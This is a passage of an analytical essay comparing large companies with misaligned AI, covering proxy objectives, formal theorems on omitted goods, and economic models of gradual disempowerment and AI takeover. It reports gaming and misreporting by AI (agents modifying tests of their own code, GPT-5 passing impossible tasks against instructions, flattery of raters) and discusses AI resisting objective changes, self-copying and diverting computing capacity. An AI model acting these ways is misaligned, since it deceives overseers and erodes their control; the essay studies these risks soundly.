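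This restraint is weaker when the victims are strangers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and cut a car's pollution while the test was running. The company sold about 11 million cars with this software, and outside researchers exposed the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well, and the company went on selling oil. So although the people in a company give us a strong reason to doubt that it would exterminate humanity, they don't give us much reason to expect it to avoid lesser harms.

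The table lists these differences alongside the similarities. The last column shows how much each difference applies to the AI agents of late 2026, which are much less capable than the superintelligence most of these writers had in mind.

| Feature | Large company | Powerful misaligned AI system | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A proxy, such as profit | A proxy, such as reward in training | Alike |
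| Knowledge of what people value | Staff have it, but it may not affect decisions | The system may have it, with the same result | Alike |
| Means to most goals | Money and influence | Money, influence and computing power | Alike |
| Speed of each step | Human | Far faster | Applies to software, much less to physical work |
| Extra workers | Months to recruit and train | Copies in minutes | Applies, within the supply of chips |
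| Unity of purpose | Employees have interests of their own | Copies have the same training | Applies in part |
| People who could refuse | Everyone who does the work | Perhaps nobody | Applies in part, since people still assign and check much of the work |
| Improving its own mind | Cannot redesign its employees' brains | Could rewrite its own program | Applies in part, since AI writes code for new models but people direct the work |
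| Rivals of equal strength | Many, as well as governments | Perhaps none | Does not apply so far |

### Speed, copies and rivals in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

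A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, a safety rule that took two years to draft and bring into force would apply to agents that handle tasks about a hundred times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Stross complained that the cookie rule came about fifteen years late, and there is far less time for such delays with AI. His history of companies is a good guide to how regulation fails, but it probably overstates how much time there will be to repair it.

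The same figures show where companies are still ahead. An airliner takes thousands of people several years to make, while 27 hours is less than a working week. At the present rate, the measure would take almost two years to reach 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. It also counts a model as able to do a task when it fails half the time, and a company that failed at half its projects would soon go out of business. The length of a task doesn't show how dangerous an agent is, since a short task can be more harmful than a long one.

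Large teams of agents could close some of this gap, as large staffs do for companies. Developers now run such teams, so it matters in practice whether copies of a model act alike. If 100 employees receive a harmful order and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 100 copies of one model have the same 1% chance but all respond in the same way, the chance that at least one refuses and reports the order is still 1%.

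Copies of an AI model can also be safer than human employees. If developers trained a model that reliably refused harmful orders, every copy would refuse, whereas no company can rely on all its employees to do so. Real teams of copies fall somewhere between all refusing and all complying, because the copies receive different instructions and see different parts of the work. But such a team still has something closer to one safeguard, which works or fails everywhere at once, than to the many weak safeguards that employees' varied consciences give a company.

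Of the differences between companies and AI, rivalry applies least at present, because several developers have models of similar ability, and governments and large companies still control far more money, buildings and weapons than any AI system does. On METR's trend, a developer six months behind the leader would have agents that can manage tasks about a third as long. That is a serious disadvantage, but many companies and countries live with larger ones. The difference in rivalry would matter much more if the leading system improved itself quickly enough to widen the gap. Companies are no guide to that possibility, because no company has ever been able to make its employees' brains work better.

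So the premises that Grace says are missing do exist, and some of them describe current systems. The claim that AI is no more dangerous than companies never followed from their similarity, and it gets weaker as AI agents become faster and more numerous than any workforce. It still fairly describes many AI systems in use today, whose mistakes people can notice and correct.

### Precedents and what they can prove

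The remaining conclusion is that the danger from AI is credible because similar things have happened before. Companies are only one of many historical precedents that people cite in discussions of AI.

In China, buyers tested milk powder for nitrogen as a sign of protein. Suppliers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, so the powder passed the test, and babies died. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from the steppe and trained them as elite soldiers, or mamluks, who had no ties except to the court. When a sultan died during a war, the mamluks controlled the army, and within a few years they took the throne. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital accidentally activated some old software. It lost $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff watched, because nobody could work out in time what to switch off.

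These cases apply to AI to very different degrees. The milk case required only a measurement used as a proxy for quality and suppliers who gained by raising it. An AI system that developers train to score well on a test is in much the same position as those suppliers. The mamluks seized Egypt because they wanted wealth and power. People disagree about whether an AI system would want such things, and the mamluk case can't settle that disagreement. Those who expect AI to seek power say it needn't be ambitious, because power helps with nearly every goal. Grace answers that for most goals, the drawbacks of seeking power outweigh the benefits.

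The Knight Capital failure is closer to a direct example than an analogy, because the trading system was already a machine that acted faster than its owners could follow. It is good evidence that human supervision can fail at that speed. But Knight itself bore most of the loss and the rest of the market kept trading, so it is just as much evidence that such a failure can stay contained.

An analogy is a sound guide when the new case shares the features that produced the outcome in the known one. Companies do harm when they competently pursue a proxy that omits something people value. AI systems can do the same, so the comparison is good evidence that this kind of harm is possible, even if nobody intends it and the system can recognise it. Anyone who thinks a highly intelligent system could not behave so stupidly has to explain why organisations full of intelligent people do. Russell's example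 of the oil industry is most useful for answering that doubt. It adds less for readers who already accept that such harm is possible, which mathematicians can also prove for simple models.

Precedents can't show how likely the harm is, because people remember the cases that ended badly, such as the collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery. A list of failures would look the same whether one case in three ended badly or one in ten thousand. To estimate how often AI causes harm, researchers have to record how AI systems behave over many trials, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

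The harm companies have done is also a poor guide to how severe the harm from misaligned AI would be. The severity of corporate harm depends on how fast a company acts, whether its staff will obey and who is strong enough to stop it, and companies and AI systems differ most in these respects. We therefore can't use the East India Company's conquests, which humanity survived, to set an upper or lower limit on the damage from AI. People have taken more than a century to warm the planet by over one degree, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. In that time they have had many chances to restrain the companies that sell these fuels, through elections, lawsuits and treaties, though they have used most of them badly. If an AI system did comparable damage in a year, they would have almost no such chances.

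## Formal results on objectives that leave something out

Historical precedents can show that a proxy objective may do harm, and mathematical models can identify the conditions under which harm is unavoidable. Economists built the first such models to explain how firms pay people.

### Paying for part of a job

In older theories of pay, a worker has only one task. A bonus makes the worker try harder, and its main drawback is that it makes income depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In their model, a bonus also shifts the worker's attention toward the tasks that are measured. Teachers who earn more when their pupils pass tests of basic skills, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing.

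If risk doesn't matter, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

B₁ − s · B₂

where B₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, B₂ is what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and s is the number of unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose an hour of test practice is worth $10 to a school and an hour of discussion is worth $12. If each hour of practice displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is $4. If it displaces a full hour, the answer is −$2, a fine for good results. A teacher could avoid the fine by letting results slip, so the school should pay no bonus at all. But if practice makes discussion easier, so that each hour of it adds half an hour of discussion, the best bonus rises to $16.

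Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly with the measured one for the worker's time. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A developer can't assume the same of an AI system, which gets its aims from training.

The same theory explains why incentives are stronger between firms than inside them. The manager of a hamburger restaurant that the chain owns typically gets no bonus for sales or profit, while a franchisee, who runs a restaurant independently under the chain's name, keeps at least 90% of sales. The franchisee can safely have this incentive because neglecting the restaurant would reduce the value of their own business. Ownership gives them no such reason to protect things that nobody owns, such as a river.

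No employment contract can list every duty. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and in 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI. They pointed out that law and custom fill the gaps in contracts between people. A removal worker whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around a vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that developers can't close the gaps by writing more, because a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every possible output to every possible input.

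### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete objective is worse than no AI system at all. A small example shows how their answer works. A town has 10 units of labour. It uses x of them to make goods and y to keep its river clean, so x + y may not exceed 10. The town's welfare is

ln x + ln y

which means that each extra unit of either good is worth less than the last. An optimiser controls the labour and counts only x.

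| Situation | Goods (x) | River (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units idle | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| The idle labour makes goods | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| One unit leaves the river | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost all labour makes goods | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Still more of it does | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Best for the town | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

The optimiser greatly improves the town's welfare at first, and at (8, 2) it looks like a success. After that, it can produce more goods only by taking labour away from cleaning the river. Welfare falls below its starting level when y drops to about 0.42. The arithmetic is the same whether the optimiser is a firm that maximises output or an AI system with a production target.

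In the general model, people care about several things, and the objective counts only some of them. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually requires decreasing another. The optimiser maximises its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that welfare then ends up below any given level, provided that the omitted goods can fall far enough and, roughly, that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or bad. Precisely, the second condition is that for any level of welfare, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. They also proved that without this condition, some incomplete objectives escape the result.

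The proof starts from the state with the highest score on the objective among all those where welfare is at least, say, 2. The optimiser can still raise that score by taking a little more from an omitted good, so the state with the highest score overall must have welfare below 2.

### Changing the assumptions

The theorem applies only when the omitted good competes for resources with something the objective counts. Suppose instead that the town's river workers can't make goods, and each activity has its own 10 units of labour. The optimiser then raises x to 10 and leaves y at 2, so welfare ends at 3.00. If the factory were a brewery that needed clean water, the optimiser would even maintain the river. Similarly, a school can safely reward test practice that helps discussion.

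Diminishing returns help to cause the harm, because the last few goods are worth little to the town but the optimiser still moves labour from the river to make them. If every unit of either good were worth the same, welfare would be x + y, and moving labour from the river to the factory would cause the town no net loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm follows when the value of each good, relative to the resources it takes, falls as its quantity rises. The optimiser keeps moving labour to the factory because it maximises the number of goods, x, rather than their worth to the town. It would do the same if it maximised ln x, which also rises with every extra good.

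The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted goods can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that divides limited attention among advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The four can total at most 20, when each is at 5. A system that counts only the first two ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is a substantial but limited loss.

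A law can set such a floor. If the town required at least one unit of labour on the river, the optimiser would stop at (9, 1), where welfare is 2.20. It would never exceed the minimum, so any error in the legal minimum would become an error in the amount of labour the river gets. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that companies and learning machines both tend to settle on the boundary of what the rules allow. They take corporate lobbying against regulations as evidence, since a company gains nothing from removing a rule that doesn't restrict it. A solution on the boundary is mathematically guaranteed only for certain simple problems, including the town's.

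Finally, the theorem describes what happens in the limit. It doesn't show how far any real system will optimize. A system that stopped at (8, 2) because that was enough would do no harm, and Grace expects many useful AI systems to be like this.

### Holding things still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything its objective omits. In the town, y would stay at 2 and the optimiser would stop at (8, 2). But whoever enforces this has to protect many things that nobody has listed, and if people could list them, they could have put them in the objective.

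The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. When the town sees its river shrinking at (8, 2), it can change the optimiser's objective to y. An extra unit of labour is worth about four times as much on the river as in the factory, so welfare rises until the optimiser reaches (5, 5). The town must then stop the optimiser, or it will keep moving labour out of the factory.

Revision works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources, prevent people from changing its objective, or move too fast. If the town checks once a month, an optimiser that moves half a unit of labour a month beyond (8, 2) will have reached (8.5, 1.5) by the next check, with welfare still at 2.55. One that moves 1.9 units a month will have reached (9.9, 0.1). This is why speed matters so much when comparing AI systems with companies.

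Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies reaches the best outcome. The combination depends on the assumptions behind both, so it is more a goal for engineers than a method they can use now.

### Whose welfare the objective leaves out

So far the town has owned the optimiser and has left the river out of its objective by mistake. If a factory owner who lives upstream owned it instead, counting only goods would be exactly what the owner wanted.

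Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities. In their example, an operator called Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and is dismayed by the effect. In the other, he learns of the effect and carries on. Only the first version is a failure of direct alignment, although the software and the damage are the same in both.

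The distinction limits what revising the objective can achieve, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person who revises it cares about everything that matters. The factory owner can see the river shrinking but has no reason to change the objective. Better alignment research would help the owner get more goods out of the optimiser. The remedy has to change what the owner wants or has to pay, for example through a tax on pollution. Korinek and Balwit add that governments could require assessments of an AI system's impact and set rules for the systems as well as for their operators. Rules for AI systems may be easier to enforce than rules for people, because testing a lending algorithm for bias is easier than testing a loan officer.

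A difficulty specific to social alignment is that society often has no agreed objective. Three voters can each rank A, B and C consistently, yet majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that AI systems respect only the comparisons on which people broadly agree. Not every harm to outsiders is a failure of social alignment, since most societies allow a firm to take customers from a rival by improving its products.

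The two kinds of misalignment can also build on each other. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for a recommendation system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for its investors. If each of these three measures has a correlation of 0.8 with the step before it, and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between revenue and the original wish is only about 0.5. Making the recommendation system follow the company's goal perfectly would remove only one of the three gaps.

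### Objectives learned from human judgements

The town's optimiser follows one fixed formula, but developers don't train current language models that way. They commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. They may also supply written principles, or reward results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

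An objective learned from people's comparisons of answers should leave out less than a formula would. LaCroix and Bengio point out that people recognise many things they can't reduce to rules, and that neural networks trained on examples have done far better at such tasks than programs built from explicit rules. They expect learned standards to capture morality better than explicit ones for the same reason. But the people comparing answers can reward only what they notice, and the model that predicts their choices makes errors of its own.

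Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to this kind of training. If an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, a system with limited effort will put too little of it into the others. Wang and Huang use this to explain flattery. Raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, so training gives too much weight to pleasing people. They explain needlessly long answers, which tend to get higher ratings, the same way.

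Their proof shows that some distortion is inevitable, but not that it is large. In their model, a system can also acquire some concern for what its designers want, including things the evaluation misses. Suppose the town's optimiser gives the river a tenth of its proper weight and maximises ln x + 0.1 ln y. It ends at about (9.1, 0.9), where welfare is 2.11, short of the best outcome but better than the start. If the weight is a hundredth, welfare falls to −0.02. A little concern for the omitted good therefore prevents most of the damage, and the outcome depends heavily on how much concern training instils.

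Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a testing budget that grows tenfold would have to cover 110 times as many pairs. They reject the reply that developers could give the whole result a single score, since one number carries little information about so many qualities. This seems too quick, because a single number can still be the right score. An optimiser that maximised ln x + ln y, for example, would reach (5, 5). It is hard, though, to find a score that responds properly to everything that matters.

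In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a much more alarming conclusion about any fixed objective that rewards outcomes rather than actions, including one learned from human choices. They ask how much information about people's wishes such an objective must contain to be safe. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in 100 is safe and a capable agent can bring about one outcome in a million, an objective that leads to a safe outcome even half the time must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

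That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs, so the theorem is worrying only with more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are extreme: for an agent that runs software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People don't learn this way, since anyone who knows that poisoning one river is bad can guess that poisoning another is bad too. In a second version of the theorem, groups of similar outcomes can share a value, but the requirement stays just as large only if an agent can usually reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them.

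Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even an objective with very little information can do better than nothing if developers limit how hard the system optimises it, just as the town did well at (8, 2). Developers already do this when they keep a language model close to its state before reward training, or stop training early. However, a limited system also does less good.

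How soon optimisation turns harmful depends on the errors in the measure. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-rated answers will usually be good. If a few errors are enormous, most of the highest-rated answers will be ones that the measure badly misjudged. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as large errors become more common relative to real differences in quality, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes a case in which performance on the real goal keeps rising to its maximum. Developers have to find out which case they are in.

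Current models do exploit the measures used to score them. Wang and Huang note that researchers still find flattery and padding in the best systems, and Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents that modified tests of their own code to improve their scores. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by disobeying. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that year, passed about three quarters of the tasks in one version. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, such passes almost disappeared. GPT-5's pass rate shows that a model can pursue the score despite clear instructions, but it doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because these tasks can't be passed honestly.

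Exploitation also depends on what developers choose to reward. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a model that is rewarded only for its words, while its user cares only about its actions. It proves that training such a model will on average produce more promises than compliance. Developers can make the reward depend partly on actions by checking the work itself, but ImpossibleBench shows that a model may then learn to satisfy the check rather than do the work.

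## Models of an economy in which AI systems do the work

An AI system that games its tests does limited harm while people still do most of the world's work and can check the rest. Some researchers worry more about a later stage, when companies and governments have handed most of that work to AI. They think markets and governments would then drift away from what people want because they no longer depended on people, even if no AI system rebelled.

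### Institutions that depend on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with two figures. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. An economy like this consists mostly of people making things for other people. The argument then has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
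2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. People who lose influence over one institution find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
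6. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and might even struggle to survive.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Governments funded by oil have less reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. Similarly, ideologies that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them, but an ideology spread by AI systems would not need healthy human followers.

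People could lose influence during an economic boom. As a rough example, suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AI raises output to 1,000, but the share that goes to wages falls to 2%, so total wages fall to 20. If the government taxes AI companies and gives workers another 100, workers have 120 to spend, twice as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

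Redistribution also makes people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the state, the economy and culture will keep one another in check. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of some of them, and taxing AI revenue, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

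The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway remained a democracy after companies found oil there, which suggests that good institutions can last for decades after a government becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But Norway still needs its workers, most workers expect to become pensioners, and there is no example yet of a country whose government needs hardly anyone.

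It also matters who owns the AI. Income that stops going to workers goes to shareholders, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply from Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good warning to anyone who hopes to live safely off shares, but in that case power passed from one group of people to another. For humanity as a whole to lose control, AI systems would have to own wealth themselves or make decisions about it that the owners could not understand or reverse.

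### A web of companies that needs nobody

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe with two parts in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and the things they can't measure suffer, as in the theorem about incomplete objectives. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems.

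Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a more economic version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and manufacturing find it quickest to deal with one another. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. For years people enjoy cheap goods while regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. When the companies no longer need to please anyone, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

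Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant gets there no matter who is in front. In Flint's terms it is an optimising system, like the coffee market that recovers from a frost, and it has no more of a goal than that market does. Making one company's AI safer would therefore not be enough. Critch thinks people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

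Christiano objected that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same web, so it is hard to see where the company would start to act against them. This is most likely to happen when the harm a company causes is spread over everyone. A company that uses up oxygen, like a factory that drops soot, harms its own shareholders only slightly and everybody else a little too. The shareholders would want a law that bound all the companies, and faithful AI systems could help them campaign for one. Critch's ending therefore requires either unfaithful AI or governments that have stopped responding to people, which is why Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state matters so much.

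Carl Shulman made a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought a long period of gradual decline would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything, with AI systems in control of the armed forces. Christiano largely agreed that the slow part might last only a year or so, but thought it was the last period in which people could still act. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

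These arguments are informal accounts of incentives, and it is easy to construct a similar account that supports the opposite conclusion. Three formal models make the assumptions explicit, and their conclusions about whether markets would restrain AI are very different.

### Machines that make copies of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine lasts for one round of production. Its software contains a single number, h, and the machine makes h copies of itself, including the software, before it makes any consumer goods. Owners control only how much electricity it gets. The ideal h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and makes only consumer goods after that.

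Suppose each machine makes 3 units of output in a round, so an ideal one produces a copy of itself and 2 units of goods. A copying error creates a few machines with an h of 1.1. If buyers can't tell the difference, these machines and their descendants multiply by 1.1 each round, and after 25 rounds there are about eleven times as many. They spread because they copy themselves more than ideal machines do, even though nobody programmed them to seek anything.

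Whether prices can stop them depends on how well buyers can read the software. If everyone can read it perfectly, the market can value any machine with an h above 1 at nothing. Its owner would then be paying for electricity to make worthless copies, so the owner leaves the machine switched off and it makes no more copies. This outcome is efficient, as the first welfare theorem would suggest. If nobody can read the software, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

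Between these extremes, buyers see an imprecise reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model, if the reading is less than perfect, however accurate it is, the only stable outcome is still the one without consumer goods.

For example, suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, and the probability of an error falls linearly to zero as its size approaches 0.1. An ideal machine cannot produce a reading above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies from any machine that does.

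| Copies a machine makes | Chance that the reading exposes it | Growth of its line per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.02 | 2% | About 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |

Halving the number of extra copies halves the machine's advantage but cuts its chance of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough deviation will almost certainly go undetected.

The proof depends on the largest errors being vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would be exposed 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% a round. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by one reading, but real buyers could keep records on thousands of related machines and average out the errors.

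Ely and Szentes make a more basic assumption, that machines install their own software in whatever they build. At present developers choose which models to copy, so a model spreads by being useful to its developer and users. Ely and Szentes's result would apply more directly if AI systems trained their successors and people could check those successors only roughly.

### A predator with reasons to hold back

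In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips would refrain from taking everything.

If people can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm it does them, the AI trades. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes only part of what they make. An AI with no rivals still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Suppose that taking everything earns the AI 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while a moderate tax earns it 40 every year. In general, if taking everything earns S at first and s afterwards, a tax earns T, and the AI values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers the tax when

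δ · (S − s) ≥ S − T

With these numbers, δ must be at least two thirds. Fishing boats keep an agreement under a similar condition, but here one party restrains itself for its own benefit. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat".

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves too little to be worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. A sufficiently patient AI accepts. Thompson describes people's position as getting worse from one case to the next, but in the model, people who trade on credit get higher payoffs than people whom an autocrat taxes.

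Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't age, but developers replace their models often, and a system that expected to be replaced soon would have little reason to protect next year's income. Rivalry between AI systems may not last. Wei Dai suggested in the discussion of Christiano's essay that AI systems could merge far more easily than companies run by people, and that some countries would allow such mergers in order to gain an advantage over others.

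The result depends mainly on the assumption that the AI needs what people make. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A superintelligence might leave zinc production to people and spend its time on harder problems. But people also use land and energy. Suppose a person produces zinc worth 10 a day to the AI, and machines could produce zinc worth 12 with the land and energy that keep the person alive. The AI would then gain by taking those resources.

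Thompson accepts that an AI might need nothing from people, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does, as the parties might in Coase's examples. People would need something that the AI wanted and could not take. So Thompson largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people are safer while others need them, but disagrees with them about how long that will last.

### An agent that serves two aims

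Pinter's model, in which AI agents may divert a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task, describes something closer to the agents that companies use now. An agent with capacity A chooses the amount b that it diverts, so as to maximise

m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the capacity that remains, and f is a proxy score that the owner doesn't value, such as a score for passing performance tests without writing good software. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to this score than the one before. X is the total capacity that all agents divert. As X rises, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely, and m(X) is the share of its profit that a firm can expect to keep.

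When agents divert more computing, useful computing becomes scarcer, so another unit of it adds more to profit. Firms would also hire fewer people at the old wage, so wages fall, and useful computing becomes more valuable still because the workers who use it cost less. In Pinter's numerical example, halving useful capacity raises the value of another unit by 74%. It would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, so most of the restraint on diversion comes from scarcity inside each firm rather than from lower wages.

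The common loss has the opposite effect, because it cuts profit but not the proxy score. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can have several equilibria. In Pinter's illustration, the loss destroys 99% of output when it happens.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss | Expected output after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% |
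| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1% |

Output in the table is a percentage of what the economy would produce with no diversion. The first and last equilibria are stable, meaning that small mistakes in the agents' expectations correct themselves, while in the middle one they grow. This resembles the stag hunt between the haulage firms. Agents have good reason to do useful work if they expect little diversion, but little to lose by chasing the score if they expect a disaster. Pinter chose these numbers to show that several equilibria are possible. Estimates supplied by AI models give only one equilibrium, with low diversion.

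The feedback depends on the agent keeping its score when a disaster ruins the firm. If the loss cut the score and the profit by the same proportion, the feedback would vanish, though diversion would still put other firms at risk. An agent that passes a test today probably keeps that score if the firm suffers a loss next month. An agent that cared about its firm's future budget would lose more from the disaster.

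Pinter also finds that firms may invest too much in AI. Each owner allows for diversion by its own agent but takes wages and the shared risk as given. When all firms expand together, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes the common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. At the margin, capacity costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141, so the excess capacity is an externality much like the soot.

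This doesn't justify a tax on all AI. In Pinter's version with two industries, software and consumer devices, more AI in device-making can make software scarcer and raise its price. The software agents then return to useful work, and total diversion can fall. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. Spending more on checking the agents' work doesn't always help either, because wages rise when every firm does it, and this offsets part of the gain. Moving a little money from new capacity to checking can still help.

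Firms may also check too little simply because other people bear part of the loss from errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result, which takes human time. Suppose a company can check an AI-written safety report for $50. An unchecked report has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost the company $2,000 and other people $20,000. Skipping the check saves the company $50 and adds only $20 to its own expected losses, so it skips the check even though the total expected loss is $220. Making the company liable for the whole loss would change its decision. But Catalini and colleagues add that companies train their future checkers through junior work, which is among the first work they automate.

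### Why the models disagree

| Model | What drives the AI | What might restrain it | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Software that copies itself more spreads | Low prices for such machines | How well buyers can read the software |
| Thompson | A wish for resources over a long future | The value of keeping people productive | The AI needs what people make |
| Pinter | Profit and a proxy score | The rising value of useful work | A shared loss hurts profit more than the score |

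Competition has opposite effects in the first two models. Thompson's AI systems compete for people who can leave, so each has a reason to treat them better. Ely and Szentes's machines compete to multiply, and one that left more for people would be outcompeted by one that left less. Which model applies depends on what an AI system must do to survive. If it has to attract human customers, competition protects them, but if it can pay for its own chips and electricity by trading with other AI systems, as in Critch's production web, competition may well harm people.

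The danger also arises at different stages in the models. Pinter's agent can do harm while firms still employ people and earn profits, so researchers could look for its behaviour now in trials with AI agents. The other two models concern machines that reproduce themselves or overpower governments, for which there is no comparable evidence.

### Developers who might all prefer to slow down

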